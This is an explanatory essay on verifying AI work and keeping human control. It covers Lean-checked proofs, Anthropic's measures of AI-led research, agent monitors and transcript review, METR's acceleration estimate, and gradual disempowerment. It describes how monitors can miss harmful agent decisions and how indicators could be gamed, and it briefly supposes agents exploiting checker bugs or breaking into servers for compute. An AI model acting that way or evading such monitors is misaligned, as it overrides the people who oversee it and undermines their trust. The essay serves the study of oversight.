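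This left people to judge the statement of the theorem, the definitions behind it and the checker. The statement was the easiest to judge because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code for themselves.

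Several checkers then examined the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results for all 175,187 of its files. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped with both the proof and the checking. This overlap doesn't matter here because the results came from the checkers, not from Claude's opinion of the proof. A checker gives the same result whoever runs it, and many other people ran their own checks.

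### The statement, the definitions and the checker

People can still get the statement of a theorem wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone might write this using Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The code compiles, but nobody could prove the statement, because it is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because a computer could then produce a correct proof of a different statement from the one intended.

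A competent reader can spot the zero in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem about symmetry. According to Xena, the definitions needed to understand what was proved take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right may be that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

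Sometimes the code proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers that autumn, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a manager who counted every paper with Lean code as verified would still be wrong in about 13 percent of cases.

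The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change its meaning to get something that compiles. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, whose Lean version they find doesn't match the written one. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from agreeing on what one short statement means. The Lean proof is enough for a reader who needs only the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

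Finally, the checker may have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one missed. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), replies that fooling both checkers took two unrelated bugs, and that programmers had already fixed the one in nanoda. The lack of earlier catches is weak evidence against independent checkers, because there had been very few such bugs to catch.

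Lean's developers now also have a newer checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under heavy human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Claude. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still make it fail, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

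### Why most work can't be checked this way

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, though no one has proved it. Few employers could describe what they want so exactly. A benefits agency could write its payment rules in a formal language and have a computer verify that each payment follows from the claimant's recorded income. This would eliminate arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't have helped the cleaner whose February wages arrived in March, because logic can't show whether a record accurately reflects someone's circumstances.

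Other goals are hard to write down. A patient wants a treatment that is worth its side effects, and a minister wants a tax reform that voters will consider fair. Even an exact specification can leave out something important, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that met its specification perfectly but ruined its owner.

AI is making formal proofs much faster to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Companies may therefore start to demand proofs that ordinary software has certain properties, such as never deleting a record without keeping a copy. But these proofs only help people who can say what the program should do.

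A correct result also doesn't show how the system behaved while producing it. When Buzzard examined Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. If the agents that proved a theorem had broken into another company's servers to get more computing power, the kernel would still accept the proof, and somebody else would have to notice the break-in.

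### What a control condition can promise

In a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, reported by The Straits Times, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The AI Security Institute would probably know of such evidence if it existed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December paper from the institute, reports that models are becoming harder to monitor.

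A pessimist can conclude that nobody can verify the control condition for the strongest systems. Experts can't grade work that is beyond them, judges in debates are often wrong, and oversight succeeds less often as the gap between overseer and system widens. Anyone who promises great benefits "provided that humans stay in control" of such systems is relying on a condition they have no good way to check, though the letter doesn't prove that oversight methods will fail.

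The Riemann proof supports a more hopeful view, because people verified it within a day even though one of the strongest systems produced it. How well people can check work therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the strength of the system. Similarly, doctors can test a new drug in a randomized trial without understanding how an AI system came up with the molecule.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | What they still have to judge |
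|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A computer checks every step | The statement, the definitions and the checker |
| New drug | A randomized trial | Whether the trial measured the right effects for long enough |
| Legal advice on questions that lawyers can answer | Lawyers grade a random sample | Whether the sample resembles the rest |
| Plan for a country's economy over 20 years | No adequate check in advance | Almost everything |

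Both views can be right, because the pessimist is talking about everything a system might do and the optimist about particular kinds of work. Nobody can currently verify a promise that people will check whatever an advanced system produces. A developer could make the narrower promise that people will act on the system's results only in listed kinds of work, each with a named check. An inspector could test that promise by choosing 100 results that people had acted on and asking for the record of the check for each.

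The narrower promise would exclude some of the work that people most want from advanced AI, including most advice on policy and strategy. It would also need a rule for work that falls into more than one category. Suppose a system proves a theorem about how a disease spreads, then recommends closing the schools. A computer can check the proof, but to evaluate the recommendation, the health minister would still have to judge whether the theorem's assumptions fit the real epidemic and how much the closures would harm children.

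## Tracking how much people still decide in AI development

The condition that people keep control of AI can stop being met within months, even if no one breaks a promise. AI research is a good place to watch for this because AI now does much of the work of building its successors. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released on 30 November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

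This could create a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. Researchers would call the loop recursive self-improvement if it ran with no human intervention. The institute is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

AI's share of the work can differ from its share of the decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next quarter. AI could do all the repairs and investigations while people still chose what to build, or people could write the code for a research plan that AI had chosen. By May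 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, but that figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

### Six levels of automation

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed some better measures. They cover how much of the company's research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars.

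At AL0, the bottom of the scale, AI plays no part. It assists people at AL1 and AL2 and collaborates with them at AL3. At AL4 it leads, doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5 it works entirely by itself.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new dataset makes a model better at chemistry. At AL0 she writes the code, runs the experiment and analyses the results. At AL3 she might design the experiment with the AI, let it write the code, and analyse the results with it. At AL4 she types "find out whether this data helps" and reads the answer the next morning. At AL5 the AI decides to run the experiment, judges the result good and adds the data to the next model's training set without anyone checking.

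In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it reached AL5.

The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent looks like an over 26-fold increase in what AI does, but part of it comes from counting only tasks that exceed a threshold. Suppose each task has a score for how much AI contributes, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a task counts as AI-led if it scores above 80. Raising the average score from 57 to 74 would increase the AI-led share from about 1 percent to about 27 percent. Another 17-point rise would bring it to about 86 percent. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but even a gradual rise could turn most researchers into supervisors within a year.

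The zero at AL5 doesn't show that engineers review the work carefully, because a task presumably stays at AL4 even if an engineer only glances at the result and clicks "approve". A company could therefore report no fully autonomous work for years while its supervisors paid less and less attention.

### Claude rates Claude

To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

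Using Claude made it practical to examine so many tasks, but the two models may share blind spots. A rater working from documents could also overstate the AI's part, because an agent logs everything it does, whereas two researchers who settle the design of an experiment over lunch leave no record. Anthropic has incentives in both directions, since a high figure might impress investors and a low one might help it avoid new restrictions.

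The line between AL3 and AL4 is also blurred. If Claude suggests three explanations for a slow training run, an engineer picks one and Claude fixes the problem, a reasonable person could call that either collaboration or leadership. Suppose 90 percent of the work is at one of these two levels, and the rater mislabels a tenth of the tasks at each level as the other. If the rater reported that AI led 26 percent of the work, the true figure would be about 21 percent. If the rater mislabeled a fifth, it would be about 13 percent. The reported figure would be too high because there are many more AL3 tasks to mislabel.

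The February figure makes such large errors less likely. If half of the work was at AL3 in February and the rater had wrongly put a tenth of that half in AL4, the reported AL4 share would have been at least 5 percent. But fewer tasks were probably close to the line between AL3 and AL4 then, so mistakes could be more common now.

Outside engineers could check the ratings by examining 200 of the tasks, interviewing the people involved and assigning their own levels without seeing Claude's. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the disclosure, also lists having a third party or another company's model check the rating model.

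### Fifty transcripts a week

Readers can use the same disclosure to estimate how much human attention the agents get. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that monitors covered all agent activity. These monitors are also AI systems. One kind checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change them. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002 percent, or one in 47,000, according to IT之家.

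Another kind of monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, or one review a week for every 600 agents on that platform. One or two in every thousand pieces of agent activity are flagged. If that rate covers the same flags, people review at most about one piece of activity in a million.

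If a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript, reading 50 takes a little over eight hours. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 16,000 hours a week, or full-time work for over 400 people.

These figures are evidence of some control. Anthropic's system can stop an agent before it acts, and did so roughly 700 times a day in August. But nearly all of the monitoring is automated, so humans are not in the loop and are barely on it. People exercise control mainly by designing the monitors, setting their thresholds and handling the few cases that reach a human. Whether this is enough depends on how good the monitors are.

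Like an override rate, the block rate can't answer that without a known error rate. Suppose the monitor blocked 20,000 of a billion decisions:

| Decisions that were really harmful | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 18,000 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 200,000 | 10% | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | 1% | 0 |

The internal monitor may be excellent, or it may let through 99 percent of harmful decisions. In Anthropic's own tests, its automated check for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary commands, which is 200 times the rate at which the internal monitor blocks decisions, rightly or wrongly. This suggests that the internal monitor has a much more permissive threshold, though the rates may not be directly comparable because a "decision" may be much smaller than a command.

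Park says that to verify this kind of oversight, outsiders would need a published detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent red-teamers trying to get past the monitors. A company can measure the detection rate by planting misbehaviour, as it would to test human reviewers.

Choosing the 50 transcripts by priority makes sense for finding the worst incidents, but people then see only what an AI system ranks as important, so they won't learn about a kind of misbehaviour that it ranks too low. Anthropic could also have people read 300 randomly chosen flagged transcripts a week, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. If none of the 300 contained serious misbehaviour, it could say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the flagged transcripts did. One percent of 100,000 is still 1,000 transcripts, but after ten weeks with no serious misbehaviour in the sample,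 the limit would fall to about 100 a week. People would need a separate sample to check activity that no monitor had flagged, and both checks would depend on their recognizing misbehaviour when they saw it.

### Two years of progress in one

Supervisors also have less time to notice problems if the research speeds up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure any speedup at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

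METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

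The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is harder to determine. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

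Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on a similar index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived. People can discover a better method without AI doing their research, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 too. But the size of the later acceleration surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

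If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up:

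growth in capability = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

Suppose computing power and efficiency each used to grow by 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. To reach a total of 4 while computing power still grows by 1, efficiency has to grow by 3, three times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding more efficient methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour (2²) and tripling it takes nine times (3²). Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra thinks the researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

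That agreement is weak evidence. The model is very simple, and METR's own research has found that people answering surveys like these have trouble giving accurate estimates. But if ten is even roughly right, a research lead who meets a team every Monday has to make decisions about what used to be ten weeks of work each time. Even if she never misses a meeting, she may learn too late that she should have stopped something.

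### What the public can't see

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra notes that the redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing the speedup mainly to AI. According to Mowshowitz, they also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although the published text still includes METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration.

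Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing how to speed up AI research would help its rivals do the same. But this leaves outsiders to take the most important judgments on trust. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some of it would not settle the matter even if it were public. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

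An earlier case shows why a second reader is useful. In February 2026 Anthropic reported, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

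By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of research, a threshold that Anthropic's safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The company's public report described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

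The public statement could be true but misleading, because "not yet 2" could mean 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra interprets the November assessment to mean that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

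Part of this disagreement comes from a threshold that doesn't specify how to treat uncertainty. If the threshold is 2 and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a company that acts when the top of the interval passes the threshold would already have acted, while one that waits for the bottom to pass it might wait another year. A company should choose between these rules before it has the data.

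### Whether reviewers can keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

For ordinary software, the constant share of reverted changes is reassuring about defects that people notice, but it doesn't measure flaws that nobody has found. If the number of changes doubles while that share stays constant, the number of reverted changes also doubles. The number of pull requests also has a weakness as a target, because a developer can double it by splitting each one in half.

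Doubling the number of changes can also double the time needed to review them. Suppose each developer used to propose four changes a week and review four of a colleague's, spending 45 minutes on each review, or three hours in total. With eight changes to review, each developer must either spend six hours reviewing or cut each review to about 22 minutes. If AI also makes the changes longer, even six hours may not be enough.

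*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. It counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share reviewed stayed at about 80 percent from early 2024. Among changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

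Review declined more sharply among "fleet operators", the people who run many agents. Their review rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they were probably already working with less review than others. It then fell below 30 percent. That drop is still worrying because AI companies are moving towards running many agents. However, public repositories may not resemble the private ones where companies build their best models, and formal reviews can be cursory.

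A better test would be whether anyone understands the work. An auditor could choose 50 merged changes at random and ask the person who approved each one to explain, without help from AI, what it does and what could go wrong. If the approvers can't explain 20 of the 50, the company has a problem that an 80 percent review rate would not reveal.

### What governments would need to see

AISI worries that faster AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. A government would have to know how fast a company's models are improving and how long they take to test to find out whether this is happening. Suppose a full safety evaluation takes 12 weeks and, every 24 weeks, a company produces a model that needs one. If the pace doubles, the testers will have no time to spare, and if it doubles again, they will fall further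 behind with every model.

The government would also need data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate, but the internal models rule this out.

AISI is also concerned that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI will have more influence on the next. To monitor this, a government needs evidence about who makes the decisions as well as who does the work. Each quarter, a company could list its 100 most important research decisions, such as which data to train on or whether to make a monitor less strict. For each decision, it would record who proposed it, what the alternatives were, and whether a person changed the plan. If people approved a long run of AI proposals without changes, that would be a reason to plant a few bad ones and see whether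 reviewers catch them.

How a company divides its computing power is another possible indicator. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI R&D computing power for safety research. The company points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a model, so this share understates the effort, and one week may not be typical.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They describe how a company could cheat, for example by running experiments on computers outside the scheme or by labelling work that makes models more capable as something else. To make this harder, a company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled harmless, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. They think stronger auditing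 could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large slowdown, but it might not be enough to monitor a safety budget that is only 6 percent of R&D.

He and colleagues cite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on audits of British universities, the usual source for the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. That is likely to happen to any indicator that can embarrass a company, so each one needs a second measure that is hard to manipulate in the same way:

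| Indicator | What it measures | How a company could game it | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D that AI leads | Who does the work | Call borderline tasks "collaboration" | Outside engineers rate a random sample blind |
| Share of agent decisions blocked | How often monitors intervene | Loosen or tighten the threshold | Catch rate on planted misbehaviour |
| Share of code changes that people review | Human attention | Approve without reading | Approvers explain random changes |
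| Growth in test scores | Whether testing can keep up | Omit internal models or choose flattering tests | Outsiders test internal models on secret tasks |
| Share of computing power for safety | Priorities | Relabel other research as safety | An auditor inspects random projects |
| Share of AI proposals that people change | Who decides | Have people make trivial changes | Planted bad proposals |

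A company would have to publish these figures often. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so an annual report could miss most of such a change. Monthly figures would show it, and a company that already logs everything its agents do could produce most of them with little extra work.

Percentages alone can also hide a growing problem. The number of harmful decisions that get through is

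missed harmful decisions = decisions × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate)

If a company's AI agents make a billion decisions a month, one in 100,000 is harmful, and the company catches 95 percent of the harmful ones, it misses 500 a month. If the agents make ten billion decisions a month a year later and nothing else changes, it misses 5,000. To keep the number at 500, the company would have to raise its catch rate to 99.5 percent. If it published only the catch rate, it could report 95 percent every month while the number of harmful decisions it missed grew tenfold.

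## Whether control of each system adds up to control of society

Each AI system in a country's banks, newspapers and ministries could have an attentive overseer with the power to stop it, and the population as a whole could still lose its say in where the country was heading. Drivers in a traffic jam are in a similar position, since each controls a car but none can clear the jam.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tried to seize power. CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which a researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". If the argument is right, overseeing each system isn't enough to produce the good outcome that conditional optimists promise.

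### How influence could drain away

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People steer governments and companies deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because institutions need them. A government needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights, and why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. They contrast these states with "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue. A ruler with oil money can keep the army and the elite loyal without relying on taxpayers, so he has less reason to listen to them.

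The next premise is that AI can replace people in all these roles. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues say this is because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to others, but AI may be able to do those too. It could also staff the police, draft laws and produce most of the profits that governments tax. People might start losing influence before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI, whose output could reflect human values less well and still sell better.

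Competition then rewards replacing people with AI. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its neighbours. Expectations speed up the replacement. If students think AI will soon read all X-rays, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals will need the AI more.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can lose influence even while every system does what its owner asked. Suppose a town's bank uses AI to approve loans, its council uses AI to plan the budget, and its newspaper uses AI to write articles. A person signs off every loan, budget and article. The bank's system finds that data centres repay loans more reliably than cafés do, and the council's finds that they bring in more tax than residents. Soon data centres also buy most of the newspaper's advertising.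 After ten years, housing and electricity cost more, and the council has less reason to care what residents think. The overseers have not stopped anything, because no single decision was wrong.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues would still require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money such a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading the rule.

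### What the critics attack

Pensioners are a counterexample to the premise that institutions serve people because they need them. Many governments treat pensioners generously, largely because they vote, even though they do little paid work and don't serve in the army. The evidence from oil states is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that it doesn't. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

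But Norway's government still needs nurses, teachers and police officers, and its pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. The premise therefore has some support, but neither side can test it on a state that could do without nearly all its citizens, because nobody has observed one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, and they dispute the premise that it will replace people. They argued again in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to build a product around it, organizations have to change how they work, and lawyers have to deal with the regulations. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety but accepts this argument. He pointed out that US unemployment was below 5 percent and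 that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. Even if they are right about the speed, a slow process can reach the same end as a fast one, and Kulveit and colleagues never assumed a sudden jump. Slow adoption mainly gives people time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that jobs will come to consist largely of controlling AI, which is a more direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues. If so, employers will still need people, provided that the controllers contribute something the business can't do without.

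Another reply is that wages may disappear, but not everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls "very rough", points out that people own the companies, so the profits from AI will go to people. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent and distribute the money. Officials and executives would keep their legal powers, and they could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. The author guesses that a world where AI is aligned but all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

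This is a good objection to the claim that everyone loses power, but it offers little comfort to people who own no shares. They would depend on payments from the state, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then have economic power over them. A government that drives a nurse out of work loses her taxes and her labour, but if she lived on state payments instead, it would save money by halving them. Her vote would have to protect her even though the government no longer needed her work.

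*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that competition is strong enough. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people could agree not to compete in ways that would remove them from power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks ordinary people would resist. People organize, and the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke major conflict before it arrives, whereas in scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In the invented town, residents might well vote out the council after the third data centre. Jedlička's historical examples show that such opposition is likely, but not that it succeeds, and a strike is a weaker threat once an employer can manage without the strikers.

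Finally, some critics deny that people lose influence when they hand over decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Most people who hire an accountant, for example, get more of what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. But a client usually finds out eventually if an accountant is bad, and can then replace him. Delegation keeps people in control only as long as they can still detect bad work and replace whoever is doing it.

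The critics make a stronger case than their opponents that not all of humanity would lose power, but they offer much less argument against the possibility that most people would.

### Whose control?

Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control over AI doesn't specify which humans. Five executives who together controlled every system would satisfy it, as would a single dictator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of effective human influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that a score doesn't show how that influence is distributed. A country could score close to 1 even if one person made all the decisions.

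AI could make dictatorship more stable than in the past. Dictators have always needed police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could help a government shut down protests before they grow. A reader can accept this part of their argument while rejecting their conclusion about humanity as a whole.

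Efforts to keep AI under human control can concentrate power too. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, stopping dangerous models from spreading would require governments to license models and restrict those that anyone can download, probably more tightly each time the technology advanced. They worry most about measures that bypass normal lawmaking, such as emergency declarations and executive orders. They would rather spend money on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage. They admit that this approach needs competent legislatures and agencies, which the United States often lacks. Leaving the decisions to AI companies wouldn't solve the problem either, because the public can't vote out their executives.

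A promise that the public will keep control therefore needs a separate condition and a way to test it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes one for the United States, requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. It argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every design choice, but that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise.

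Legislators can approve things without reading them, just as reviewers can, so the condition should also cover what happens when they say no. For example, it might bar ministries from using AI to decide tax, benefit or immigration cases unless parliament has approved that use within the past two years. If parliament withdrew its approval, the ministry would have 90 days to stop using the system and would have to keep handling at least 80 percent of its usual cases. An inspector could test this with a drill.

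Even this condition protects only the voters of the country that can enforce it. If a Kenyan ministry depends on an American company's model, Congress may have more power over the model than Kenya's parliament does.

### What a country could measure

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that a gradual problem gives people time to react, but this holds only if someone is measuring the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the concept still needs a formal definition, but expresses hope that studies over time could detect a loss of control before the worst effects. Most of the suggested measures show how much AI does. Four others come closer to showing whether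 people could still change the result.

An auditor could pick 500 consequential public decisions at random, such as tax bills and visa refusals, and check how many an official could fully undo within 30 days. Some harms, such as a year spent in detention, can't be undone even if officials reverse the decision. It would be hard to agree on which decisions are consequential. The auditor should also test whether officials can reverse thousands of decisions at once, because a faulty system usually makes more than one mistake. British government departments publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, including how people can ask for a review. These records would help an auditor choose cases, but they don't show how long a reversal takes.

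**Public revenue from work.** This is the easiest of the four to measure, because finance ministries publish tax receipts and the OECD compares them across countries. In the United States, individual income taxes bring in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, though the income tax also covers dividends and capital gains. Sales taxes also depend partly on wages. Suppose a government gets 50 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, 30 percent from sales taxes and 20 percent from taxes on capital. If wages pay for two thirds of what people buy, 70 percent of its revenue depends on work (50 + ⅔ × 30).

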